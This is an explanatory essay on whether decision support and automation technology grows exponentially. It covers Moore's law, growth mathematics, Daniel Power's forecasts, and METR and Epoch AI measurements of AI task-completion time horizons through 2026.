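# Whether decision support and automation are growing exponentially, and how far technological progress can be predicted

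## Decision support, automation and the meanings of exponential growth

A decision support system (DSS) is software that supplies data, models or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. Decision automation is software that makes and carries out decisions without a person approving each one. Organisations have used both since the 1960s, at first mainly in business and the military, and later also in medicine, farming and public administration. Both run on computers, and computing has an exponential trend known as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Writers on decision support have described their own field in similar terms, and some hold that the speed of innovation in it is itself increasing exponentially. "Increasing exponentially" has at least two meanings, one much stronger than the other, and people apply it to several different quantities.

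### Who makes the final choice

Daniel Power, a professor of information systems who edited a long-running website on decision support, wrote in *What is decision automation?* (Power, 2004) that a decision automation system is not a decision support system, because an automated process runs without human intervention. Sensors or databases supply the inputs, a program applies rules or a statistical model to them, and an "effector" acts on the result by changing a record, sending a message or moving an object. People still choose the rules and methods in advance, but they no longer decide individual cases.

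Fifteen years later he was less strict about the boundary. *Decision Systems Redux* (Power, Heavin and Keenan, 2019) treats support and automation as two kinds of "decision system" on one continuum. The two positions are reasonably compatible if the continuum measures who makes the final choice.

A drug-interaction alert is closer to decision support than to automation. When a doctor or pharmacist selects a medicine that could interact with another the patient already takes, the software interrupts with a message. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* (Biady, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes how the message explains the interaction and its possible harms, and often recommends monitoring, a different dose or stopping a drug. Clinicians can override the advice, and mostly do. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced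 by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians at one Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts in 2020, about 92%. The most common reason they gave was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, so an override doesn't necessarily mean that the doctor ignored the advice.

An automatic credit decision is at the other end. The European Commission gives the refusal of an online credit application as its example of automated processing that significantly affects a person. The applicant fills in a form, and a program retrieves the credit record, computes a score, compares it with a cut-off and sends the refusal. No employee looks at the case unless the applicant complains.

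Most real systems lie somewhere between the two, partly because a decision has several stages. The human factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four functions that can be automated: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. The drug alert automates the first two and suggests an action, while the credit program automates all four. A lender can also let the software settle clear applications and send doubtful ones to a loan officer. Power and colleagues imagine a system that is 95% automated, with people handling the more complex cases.

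A product's label is a poor guide to how automated it is. Under Britain's *Data Protection Act 2018*, in provisions on law enforcement that came fully into force in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the British data-protection regulator, applies the same test more widely and notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" because some human involvement remains. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the regulator found that some employers called their recruitment tools decision support when, in practice, the tools often made the decisions without meaningful human involvement. If a clerk approves every recommendation without reading it, the system is close to fully automated.

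### From planning models to language-model agents

In 1960 the economist Herbert Simon separated programmed decisions, which are routine enough for a fixed procedure, from non-programmed ones, which are novel or poorly structured. Business computers of that decade handled programmed decisions. According to *A Look Toward the Future* (Hosack, Hall and colleagues, 2012), they processed transactions in batches, and changing a report required a programmer and could take a month. Time-sharing, which let several people work interactively on one machine, let computers help with non-programmed decisions too. In 1966 Michael Scott Morton, a doctoral student at Harvard, had marketing and production managers plan the output of laundry equipment using a light pen and a screen connected by modem to a pair of Univac computers. Power, in *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems*, calls this work a major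 turning point. Like most systems of its time, Scott Morton's was built around a quantitative model of the planning problem. In 1971 Scott Morton and Anthony Gorry published the term "decision support system" for systems that deal with semi-structured and unstructured decisions.

Spreadsheets let managers run such models on their own computers. Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston created VisiCalc in 1978, and the IBM PC followed in 1981, with Lotus 1-2-3 soon after. Hosack and colleagues note an awkward side effect. Each department built its own model, and managers arrived at meetings with conflicting analyses. Other developers worked on the data. In 1985 Procter & Gamble began using a system that linked its sales information with readings from checkout scanners, and by the 1990s large firms were building data warehouses, databases that gather a company's records in one place for analysis. From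 about 1995, managers could use models and warehouses through a web browser, without special software on their own machines.

Artificial intelligence entered the field through expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from a human specialist. A Stanford team built an early one, DENDRAL, in 1965, and its successor MYCIN helped physicians diagnose blood diseases. These systems took a lot of work to build because an expert had to spell out every rule. Machine learning avoids much of that work by deriving rules from past records, such as payments that turned out to be fraudulent, and Power and colleagues name it as the basis of many modern decision systems. The newest systems are agents built on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. An agent receives a goal in ordinary language, works out steps towards it and calls other programs to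 carry them out. Its place on the scale from decision support to decision automation depends on its permissions. An agent that drafts refunds for a clerk to approve is decision support, but it becomes decision automation if it has authority to pay them.

### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it rises by the same percentage in every unit of time. Write x0 for its starting level and d for its doubling time, the time in which it doubles. Its level at time t is then

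x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/d)

At t = d the exponent is 1 and the quantity has doubled, and by t = 2d it has quadrupled. If d is in years, the quantity grows by 2^(1/d) − 1 a year, which is about 41% for a doubling time of two years and about 7% for ten years.

Taking the logarithm to base 2 of both sides gives

log2 x(t) = log2 x0 + t/d

which is the equation of a straight line. It starts at log2 x0 and climbs by 1/d each year. This is why forecasters like to draw growth on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios and the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 100 to 200. A straight line on such a chart means constant percentage growth, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the line bends upwards, the percentage rate is rising; if it bends downwards, the rate is falling.

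Two measurements are enough to calculate a doubling time, but not to show that growth was exponential, because curves of almost any shape can pass through two points. Power reports that Wal-Mart's data warehouse held more than 5 terabytes in 1995 and more than 24 in 1997. Taken at face value, those figures show growth by a factor of 4.8 in about 24 months. That is 2.26 doublings, or one every ten and a half months. It would take at least a third measurement to begin to test whether the doubling time stayed constant.

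### Two readings of "the speed is increasing exponentially"

Speed, in the ordinary sense, is change per unit of time. For a quantity that grows exponentially, calculus gives it as

dx/dt = (ln 2 / d) · x(t)

When growth is exponential, its speed is a fixed multiple of the level. If the level doubles every two years, so do the speed and the acceleration. On this reading, the statement that the speed of progress is increasing exponentially may be true and important, but it only restates the claim that progress is exponential.

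On the other reading, "speed" means the percentage growth rate. If that rate rises, growth is super-exponential and each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the table, two quantities start at 16. The first grows by 50% every year, while the second's growth rate rises by 25 percentage points a year.

| Year | Exponential: level | Gain in the year | Growth | Super-exponential: level | Gain in the year | Growth |
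|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | – | – | 16 | – | – |
| 1 | 24 | 8 | 50% | 24 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 36 | 12 | 50% | 42 | 18 | 75% |
| 3 | 54 | 18 | 50% | 84 | 42 | 100% |
| 4 | 81 | 27 | 50% | 189 | 105 | 125% |

The yearly gain rises in both series, so an observer who watched only the gains would call both accelerating. The growth columns show that the first series grows at a steady 50% a year, with a constant doubling time of 1.7 years, while the second series' doubling time has fallen to half that by the fourth year. The two series are identical after one year and differ by 6 units in about 40 after two, a gap that a modest measurement error could hide. By year four the second is more than twice the first.

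Taken literally, the stronger reading can imply an impossible future. Suppose the first doubling takes four years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to eight years, and the quantity would have to double infinitely often within that time. No real quantity can do that, so growth of this kind can describe a period of history but must stop or slow at some point. Milder forms of super-exponential growth, including the one in the table, have no such end date, although they too soon outgrow any exponential.

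Growth can "accelerate" in the everyday sense without satisfying either reading. Hosack and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers that mention decision support systems and found 284 from the 1970s, 5,190 from the 1980s, 17,600 from the 1990s and 34,500 from the 2000s. The increase between decades rose from about 4,900 papers to 12,400 and then 16,900, but the growth factor fell from 18 to 3.4 to just under 2. By this count, the literature was accelerating but growing more slowly than an exponential. Power wrote in 2004 that the number and diversity of decision automation applications had greatly increased, and that this trend "is accelerating". His description is compatible with both readings and with this slower growth.

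### Four quantities called progress

A description of growth needs to include what is growing as well as the shape of the curve, because "progress" in decision support may refer to performance, price, adoption or the number of new inventions per year.

Performance is how well a system does its task. In the 1940s and 1950s, no computer could solve a linear programming problem (finding the best plan under a set of limits) with thousands of unknowns; by the 1960s, some problems of that size had become practical to solve. Performance is the hardest of the four to measure. Suppose a fraud detector's error rate falls from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1%, which is an exponential decline. The same improvement raises its accuracy from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, which seems to be levelling off. A claim of exponential progress in performance therefore means little without a stated measure.

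Price, meaning the cost of a given level of performance, usually falls. If it falls at a constant percentage rate, the formula still applies, with a halving time in place of the doubling time. A lower price can matter even when decisions do not improve. Power argued in 2004 that cheaper and more widespread computing was making automation worthwhile in situations where it had been too expensive.

Adoption is the share of possible users who use a technology, as distinct from what the technology can do. According to the ICO, 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data used automated decision-making in 2024, as did 10% of large firms. These shares also depend on the definition, since a firm that calls its system decision support is not counted. Adoption can grow exponentially only for a limited time, because a share cannot exceed 100%.

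Unlike the other three quantities, the number of new inventions per year is already a rate. If a field produces ten inventions every year, its total number of inventions grows in a straight line, but if the yearly number doubles at regular intervals, the total soon grows exponentially with the same doubling time. Read literally, "The speed of innovation is increasing exponentially" is a claim about this rate. To test it, a researcher would first have to decide what counts as one invention, and whether VisiCalc should count the same as a minor update to a reporting tool.

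The four influence one another, but a growth rate measured for one does not apply to the others. Processors may double in speed every two years while the share of hospitals using drug alerts rises by only a percentage point or two, or stays flat because every hospital already uses them.

Power remarks at the end of his history that forecasters use the past to predict the future either by analogy or by projecting trends. Projecting trends, or trend extrapolation, means fitting a line or curve to past data and extending it. An S-curve, or logistic curve, describes growth that starts out nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. A hindcast tests a forecasting method by using it to predict past values from only the data available before them. For example, a forecaster might fit a trend to prices up to 2010, extend it to 2020, and compare the result with what buyers paid.

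## The argument that decision support innovation is accelerating

The parts of computers have improved exponentially for decades, which may suggest that decision support has too. Daniel Power came close to this conclusion several times over twenty years, mostly in *DSS News*, the newsletter he edited, but he worded his claims more carefully.

In the online book *Gaining Competitive Advantage with DSS*, Power (2001) wrote that the pace of technology change was "speeding up, not slowing down". In the column *How has and will Moore's Law impact computerized decision support?*, Power (2003) argued that better chips had stimulated and enabled new kinds of decision support. Power (2014) updated the column under the same title and again opened by saying that laws like Moore's offer some comfort in an uncertain world. In *Why is anticipatory technology decision-making important?*, Power (2020) began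 by stating that technology change "is accelerating and advancing", then urged managers to look for the harm it might do.

These remarks about speed concern technology in general. The only exponential in the March 2003 column is Moore's count of transistors, and Power does not extend it to the speed of innovation in decision support. The stronger wording appears in Deloitte's *From exponential technologies to exponential innovation*, a consultancy report about technology as a whole. Deloitte describes a virtuous cycle in which better technology enables innovation, which becomes a platform for further improvement, so that innovation accelerates exponentially. Applied to decision support, the full argument has four steps:

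1. The components of computers improve exponentially.
2. Developers build decision support systems from those components, so better components make better systems possible.
3. Decision support therefore improves exponentially.
4. Each advance helps people make the next one sooner, so the rate of improvement itself rises.

Without the last step, the argument leads at most to a constant doubling time.

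### Power's chip counts

Power supports the claim about components with a list of Intel processors. The 4004 of 1971 had 2,250 components. The Pentium 4, which Intel announced about 18 months after the Pentium III of 1999, had 42 million. The count grew by a factor of about 18,700 in 29 years, which is 14.2 doublings, or one about every two years. The list has nine other processors between these two, enough for a rough check on whether the rate stayed constant.

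| Processors | Years | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4004 to 8086 | 1971–1978 | 12.9 | 1.9 years |
| 8086 to 486 DX | 1978–1989 | 40.7 | 2.1 years |
| 486 DX to Pentium II | 1989–1997 | 6.4 | 3.0 years |
| Pentium II to Pentium 4 | 1997–2000 | 5.6 | 1.2 years |

This record shows uneven growth but no lasting acceleration. The last two rows together give a doubling time of 2.1 years, the same as in the eleven years before. Someone who looked at the record in 1997 could have said that progress was slowing, and three years later that it was speeding up dramatically.

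The popular version of Moore's law, with a doubling every 18 months, fits these figures badly. Starting from the 4004, it predicts about 1.5 billion components on the Pentium 4, roughly 35 times the actual number. Doubling every two years gives 52 million, which is reasonably close. Tweney's *Does Moore's Law still hold true?* reports that Ilkka Tuomi, a visiting scholar at a European Commission research centre, examined the law's many variants and concluded that it had never fitted the data very well.

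Each variant measures an input to decision support. Doubling the number of components on a chip doesn't necessarily double the accuracy of a sales forecast or improve the choice made by the manager who reads it.

### Why chips kept doubling

Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, plotted the number of components on chips made between 1959 and 1965 and found a nearly straight line on logarithmic paper. He extended it for ten years, from about 64 components in 1965 to about 65,000 in 1975, a doubling every year. In 1975, with more data, he lengthened the doubling time to two years, which cut the growth rate from 100% a year to 41%. His colleague David House later said that chip speed doubled every 18 months, because engineers were raising clock speeds as well as adding components. This is probably the source of the popular 18-month version of Moore's law.

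The law also became a target. Power calls it a stimulus and benchmark for the semiconductor industry, and adds, "Expectations matter!" A chip maker that expects its rivals to double their component counts within two years has a strong reason to plan for the same. But a shared target cannot be the whole explanation, since car makers could not double fuel economy every two years for three decades by agreeing to do so. Chips have an unusual advantage because they consist of huge numbers of nearly identical parts. If engineers shrink each part to 71% of its former length and width, twice as many fit in the same area. Decision support has no equivalent, since engineers cannot double the quality of a credit model's judgments by shrinking its parts.

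Even for chips, each doubling has become more expensive. The cost of a factory for new chips doubles about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law. If components double every two years, the factory for each new doubling costs about 41% more than the last, and over the 29 years of Power's list the cost would have risen roughly 150-fold. A constant percentage rate of progress has therefore required exponentially growing investment. The industry can keep this up as long as sales grow fast enough to pay for the next factory, as they did for decades. But progress in chips then depends on finding ever more buyers, which is much less dependable than a law of engineering.

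Some measures of chip performance stopped doubling. Personal computers had clock speeds of about 5 megahertz in 1981 and 2 gigahertz in 2000, a doubling every 2.2 years. Engineers could raise clock speeds because smaller transistors needed proportionately less power, a relationship called Dennard scaling. As transistors became very small, they leaked current and produced more heat than Dennard scaling predicted. Removing that heat became too expensive, and from about 2002 clock speeds levelled off near 3.5 gigahertz.

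Manufacturers responded by putting several processor cores on one chip, which helps only if a program can divide its work among them. Let p be the share of the work that must run in sequence and n the number of cores. The program then runs faster by a factor of

1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

which is known as Amdahl's law. With p at 10%, eight cores make the program 4.7 times faster and 64 cores 8.8 times, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. A planning model in which every step needs the result of the previous one gains little. Checking a million card payments for fraud gains a great deal, because each core can take its own batch. Since the early 2000s, then, the benefit of additional components has varied more from one decision problem to another.

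A faster chip also needs memory, storage and a network that can keep up with it, and people have to buy and use the resulting machine. Users therefore experience exponential progress only if it occurs in the chip, the complete system and the community of users. For complete computers, both speed and the number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.6 years between 1946 and 2009. The number of users also tends to grow exponentially at first, since each new user can demonstrate the technology to others, but growth slows when few non-users remain. Optimists point out that companies can then move to a new technology with its own S-curve, and that a series of such jumps can look like one long exponential.

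### From components to decisions

A 2007 newspaper column, the Star-Bulletin's *42 years later, is Moore's Law still relevant?*, named the assumption that links chips to decision-making. Its "utility corollary" to Moore's law holds that the usefulness of computers must keep up with their processing power, though the column conceded that usefulness is much more subjective and harder to measure. eWeek's trade-press article *Internet Insight* linked processing power directly to decision-making. It forecast that, if engineers could build circuits from molecular transistors, chips might within 15 years have enough power for speech, senses and decision-making close to human intelligence. Even with that much power, someone would still have to work out how to program these functions.

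Power makes a more modest connection by matching generations of chips to the systems they made possible. The earliest integrated circuits provided limited decision support for the Apollo missions. Chips of the late 1970s made spreadsheets possible, and the 386 and 486 processors did the same for group decision support, software that helps several people reach a decision. Larger and faster memory in the early 1990s made data warehouses feasible. These systems clearly needed better hardware, but they needed other things too. Power and colleagues quote people who had worked with the mathematician George Dantzig, who credited the first practical solutions of large linear programs to progress in "hardware, algorithms, and software". Hardware can also improve before decision support makes much use of it. In 2003 Power observed that the graphics capability of the Pentium 4 was more visible in video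 games than in decision support.

Hardware costs can also fall exponentially while the number of applications grows much more slowly. Suppose the cost of running a system halves every two years, starting at $1 million. If ten possible applications are worth between $500,000 and $1 million to their users, another ten between $250,000 and $500,000, and ten more in each lower band, then each halving makes ten more applications worth their cost, and the total grows linearly. The total would grow exponentially if the bands held ten applications, then twenty, then forty. Moore's law is compatible with both patterns. Power's list includes only a handful of new kinds of system in about thirty years, which looks more like linear growth, although he was not trying to count every one.

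Better components also take time to come into use. In March 2003, Power estimated this delay at two to three years for improvements in microelectronics. Six months later, in *What is Advanced or Next Generation Decision Support?*, Power (2003) wrote that leading-edge technologies foreshadow widespread decision support capabilities by about five to eight years. The first estimate may refer to first applications and the second to general use, and he gave no data for either. If component counts double every two years, a delay of two to three years means working with chips that have between a half and a third of the latest component count, and a delay of five to eight years means between a sixth and a sixteenth.

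A constant delay would not weaken the argument for exponential progress, because it moves the curve to a later date without changing the doubling time. A lengthening delay would weaken the argument, because it increases the doubling time. If the delay grew by six months every year, the hardware behind decision support would double every four years instead of every two.

### Power's expectations for advanced decision support

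In his September 2003 column, Power also listed what he thought possible "in the near future". He gave no date, but his own estimate of five to eight years suggests roughly 2008 to 2011. He expected customisable, high-resolution graphical interfaces, which did become common. By June 2014 his newsletter was carrying a headline about an English health-service support unit that used Tableau, a program for exploring data through interactive charts.

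He also expected dynamic, real-time analysis of data. It arrived early, at least as a product. In October 2005 the newsletter listed the general release of real-time predictive software from Siebel Systems. The forecast was fairly safe, though. Power (2005) remarked in *What will the DSS headline be in FORTUNE Magazine in 2010?* that people had already been discussing real-time decision making for 20 years.

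His expectation of wearable, wireless devices was half right. Apple introduced the iPhone in January 2007, and smartphones soon gave managers access to data and analysis away from their desks. Wearable computers have been far less important for business decisions. His least successful expectation was probably that managers would use powerful, easily built visual simulations to "envision" the future. Engineers and logistics specialists use such models, but they have not replaced the spreadsheet as a manager's everyday planning tool.

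Power ruled out anything like HAL, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, for the near future, and he was right within that time frame. Two decades later, people could discuss a decision with a computer in ordinary language by using language models, which his list did not include.

He predicted the direction of development well and its timing reasonably well. We can infer little from this about whether development was accelerating, because most of what he listed already existed in some form in 2003, and he did not predict how fast any of it would improve. In his 2005 column, he hoped to see a 2010 headline about "The Wired CEO", who would receive alerts and track competitors in real time. But he recalled that a 1982 article, "The CEO Goes On-Line", had exaggerated how quickly chief executives were adopting personal computers, and he noted that many were still not online 23 years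 later.

### Whether each advance speeds the next

Power saw a "mutually beneficial relationship" between semiconductors and the decision support applications built on them. The benefits could plausibly run both ways, since software sales create demand for better chips and engineers use software to design those chips. Data can produce a similar cycle. A company that gains from analysing its records has a reason to collect more of them, and the additional records create a need for new analytical tools.

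Such feedback makes growth faster in absolute terms, but its strength determines whether doubling times become shorter. Suppose the speed of progress depends on the level x already reached:

dx/dt = k · x^p

Here k is a positive constant and p measures how strongly past progress helps future progress. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. If p is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If p is 1.5, each doubling takes only 71% as long as the last, which is super-exponential growth. If p is 0.5, each takes 41% longer. In all three cases, past progress speeds up later progress. The fourth step of the argument requires evidence that p is greater than 1 for decision support. A description of a virtuous cycle, such as Deloitte's, isn't enough, because all three cases involve such a cycle.

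The inventor Ray Kurzweil has made the best-known case for the stronger kind of feedback. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that people use each generation of technology to create the next, so the pace of change keeps increasing. Around 2000 he argued that a shift that once took forty years might take six, and that the next twenty years would bring as much progress as the whole twentieth century. He supported his view with a graph of computing speed that starts in 1900 and covers five families of technology, each replacing the one before.

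Over a period that long, some evidence supports him. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on research goals in information technology, reports that computing performance per dollar doubled every seven years between 1890 and 1960. By the time of the paper, its version of Moore's law had a doubling time of 18 months. Taken at face value, these figures mean that growth rose from about 10% a year to almost 60%. But a faster rate after the transistor arrived doesn't mean that the rate will keep increasing. The doubling time for Power's processors showed no sustained fall between 1971 and 2000, and clock speeds levelled off soon afterwards.

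*What Next?* also says that the next 18 months would bring as much new storage and processing as had ever been built. This does not by itself show acceleration, because it holds for any quantity whose yearly additions have been doubling steadily for a long time. For example, additions of 1, 2, 4 and 8 total 15, and the next addition is 16. The same comparison could have been made one or ten doublings earlier.

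Exponential growth also looks the same as the early part of an S-curve. *Technological forecasting*, an overview on the website LessWrong, makes this objection to exponential models such as Kurzweil's, and adds that every real-world exponential eventually ends. Kurzweil answers that a new technology takes over when the old one reaches its limit. This has happened repeatedly in computing, but each time it required a good enough successor to be ready in time, and past successes don't guarantee that the next one will be.

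The impression that change is speeding up is also much older than the current technology. In 1960 Herbert Simon attributed the "rapidity of change" in programmed decision making partly to several related innovations arriving together. Power described technology as accelerating in 2001 and again in 2020. All of these descriptions could have been right even if the percentage growth rate had never changed.

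### Measuring innovation in decision support

Testing the claim properly would require a consistent measure of innovation itself over many years. Publications are the easiest thing to count. *What Next?* gives a growth rate of about 15% a year for the computing literature, which doubles it every five years. With hardware doubling every 18 months, computing power would have grown tenfold in that time. In decision support, the count by Hosack and colleagues suggested that even the percentage growth of the literature had been falling. Papers are a crude measure, since one that repeats an old survey counts as much as one that introduces an important method. Eom's *Longitudinal Author Cocitation Mapping* (2015) offers a richer record of decision support research from 1969 to 2012, based on which authors are cited together. Its maps show how the field's specialties changed, but not how quickly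 its systems improved.

Patents and product launches are closer to working systems. Patent counts cover many decades, but they also change with the law on software and companies' filing habits. Product counts depend heavily on who compiles them. Power's newsletter listed 25 news items for eleven days of September 2003, while the issue of 7 June 2020 carried two recent headlines. The number fell because the newsletter had changed its format, so the drop isn't evidence that innovation collapsed.

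One way to measure automation is to survey organisations about how many decisions they have handed to software. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) proposes a questionnaire with a section on the "decision automation rate". A company that makes all its recurring decisions without AI scores 1. It scores 5 if AI recommends 10–30% of decisions and a person must approve them, and 9 if more than 55% are fully automated, with people reviewing only exceptions. Repeating the survey every year could be useful, but it would measure adoption more than innovation. The scale also combines the share of decisions involving AI with the degree of human control, so a company where AI recommends 80% of decisions and a person approves every one has no obvious place on it. Researchers also could not calculate a doubling time from the scores, because a score of 3 does not necessarily represent three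 times as much automation as a score of 1.

The most informative measure would be the quality of the decisions. A researcher could take a fixed set of past decisions with known outcomes, give the same information to successive generations of software, and calculate how much worse each system's choices were than the best available ones. This is fairly straightforward for planning problems, and running old and new programs on the same computer would separate the effect of better algorithms from that of faster hardware. Decision support is harder to test because a person makes the final choice. The experiment would need comparable groups of managers for each generation of software, and some managers would have to learn systems that had been obsolete for decades. No published series appears to have tracked decision quality this way over the field's history. AI systems that complete tasks on their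 own are easier to compare, since researchers can give the same tasks to each new model and score the results.

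## What measurements of AI systems show about the rate of progress

Language models are the newest basis for decision support and automation. The best-known series of measurements of these models comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a skilled human.

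### How METR builds the time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current estimates, describes a typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

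METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. A model then attempts each task several times. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the last step is to fit a logistic curve to the model's success against the logarithm of task length. One way to write this curve is

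P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, P(t) is the model's chance of success, and b measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h · 4^(−1/b), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1 and a smaller fraction if b is smaller.

Time horizons are based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work independently, as one of the method's main developers explained in a METR (2026) note. People often confuse the two. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third,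 and had mixed results on the rest.

### The series to 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, called the new version Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows five of them.

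| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 |

Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR estimated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes the other three in the table.

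In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. The correction, described in a note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026), lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. January's figures, including the 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, predate the correction. A 20% cut is about a third of one doubling, so it delays the trend by one or two months and makes it slightly less steep.

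A bigger problem is that the task suite has too few hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and the newest models fail few of the tasks in the suite. Only 31 tasks are eight hours or longer, and METR timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the other 26. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the suite as "now nearly saturated", and since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

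METR published a new set of evaluations on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

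### How the choice of window drives the forecast

METR's January release gives three doubling times for the 50% horizon, depending on when the data begin. A horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 that doubles every d days reaches 320 · 2^(365/d) minutes a year later.

| Data used | Doubling time | Projected horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
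| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

The highest forecast is almost five times the lowest after one year, and 23 times after two. By comparison, the March correction changes each forecast by at most a fifth. All three forecasts exceed 16 hours, so Time Horizon 1.1 cannot show which was right. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and writer Ramez Naam cites Benjamin Todd's estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that refers to 50% success, it favours the middle forecast, but Todd inferred it from Anthropic's capability index instead of testing models on tasks that long.

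Super-exponential growth would produce doubling times that shorten as the window moves closer to the present. So would a single change of pace in 2024, with a constant doubling time before it and a shorter one after it. METR compared exponential growth with a hyperbolic curve, a kind of super-exponential growth, and the exponential fitted much better. But that comparison covered models only up to March 2025, so it missed most of the recent fast growth.

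Measurement error in a single data point can also look like acceleration. The horizons in the first table doubled every 174 days on average from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and every 113 days from there to Opus 4.5. If the true figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 106 minutes, the top of its confidence interval, the doubling times would be 145 and 171 days, a slowdown. An error that large in one model's figure alone is unlikely, because all the models attempted mostly the same tasks and share much of the error.

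The measured rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to the larger suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although most of the models were the same. Time horizon estimates went down for versions of GPT-4 and up for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models made the easier of these gains between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of their rapid progress in that period may be an effect of measuring progress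 by task length. This effect can't explain the later growth from one hour to 16 hours.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is less uncertain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and for failed attempts by people, which METR leaves out. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. The slope could be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because the longest tasks would then appear shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

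### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measures a wider range of abilities. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one score for each model. A single benchmark stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it, but an index can still measure progress by including harder ones.

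Epoch estimates that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The second rate is only 17% higher and comes from a different version of the index, so growth appears roughly steady.

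The index alone can't show whether progress is linear or exponential, because its points have no natural unit. A rise from 140 to 154 doesn't mean that a model is 10% more capable. If Epoch replaced each score x with 2^(x/5), every model would keep its rank, but steady growth in points would become exponential growth.

Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, and 16.4 points a year means one every 111 days. The 130-day figure is almost identical to METR's doubling time since 2023. The agreement is only mild confirmation, because the rule comes from models that METR had measured, but it suggests that steady growth in the index and exponential growth in time horizons describe the same progress.

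### Price per token and price per task

AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that is often shorter than a word. A buyer cares more about the price of a finished task. If failures are easy to spot and the buyer simply tries again, that price is

cost per completed task = (price per token × tokens per attempt) / success rate

If the token price halves but a new model uses twice as many tokens, an attempt at a task costs the same as before. This happens because many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. When failures are hard to spot, the buyer also has to pay someone to check the work, and that cost doesn't fall with the price of tokens.

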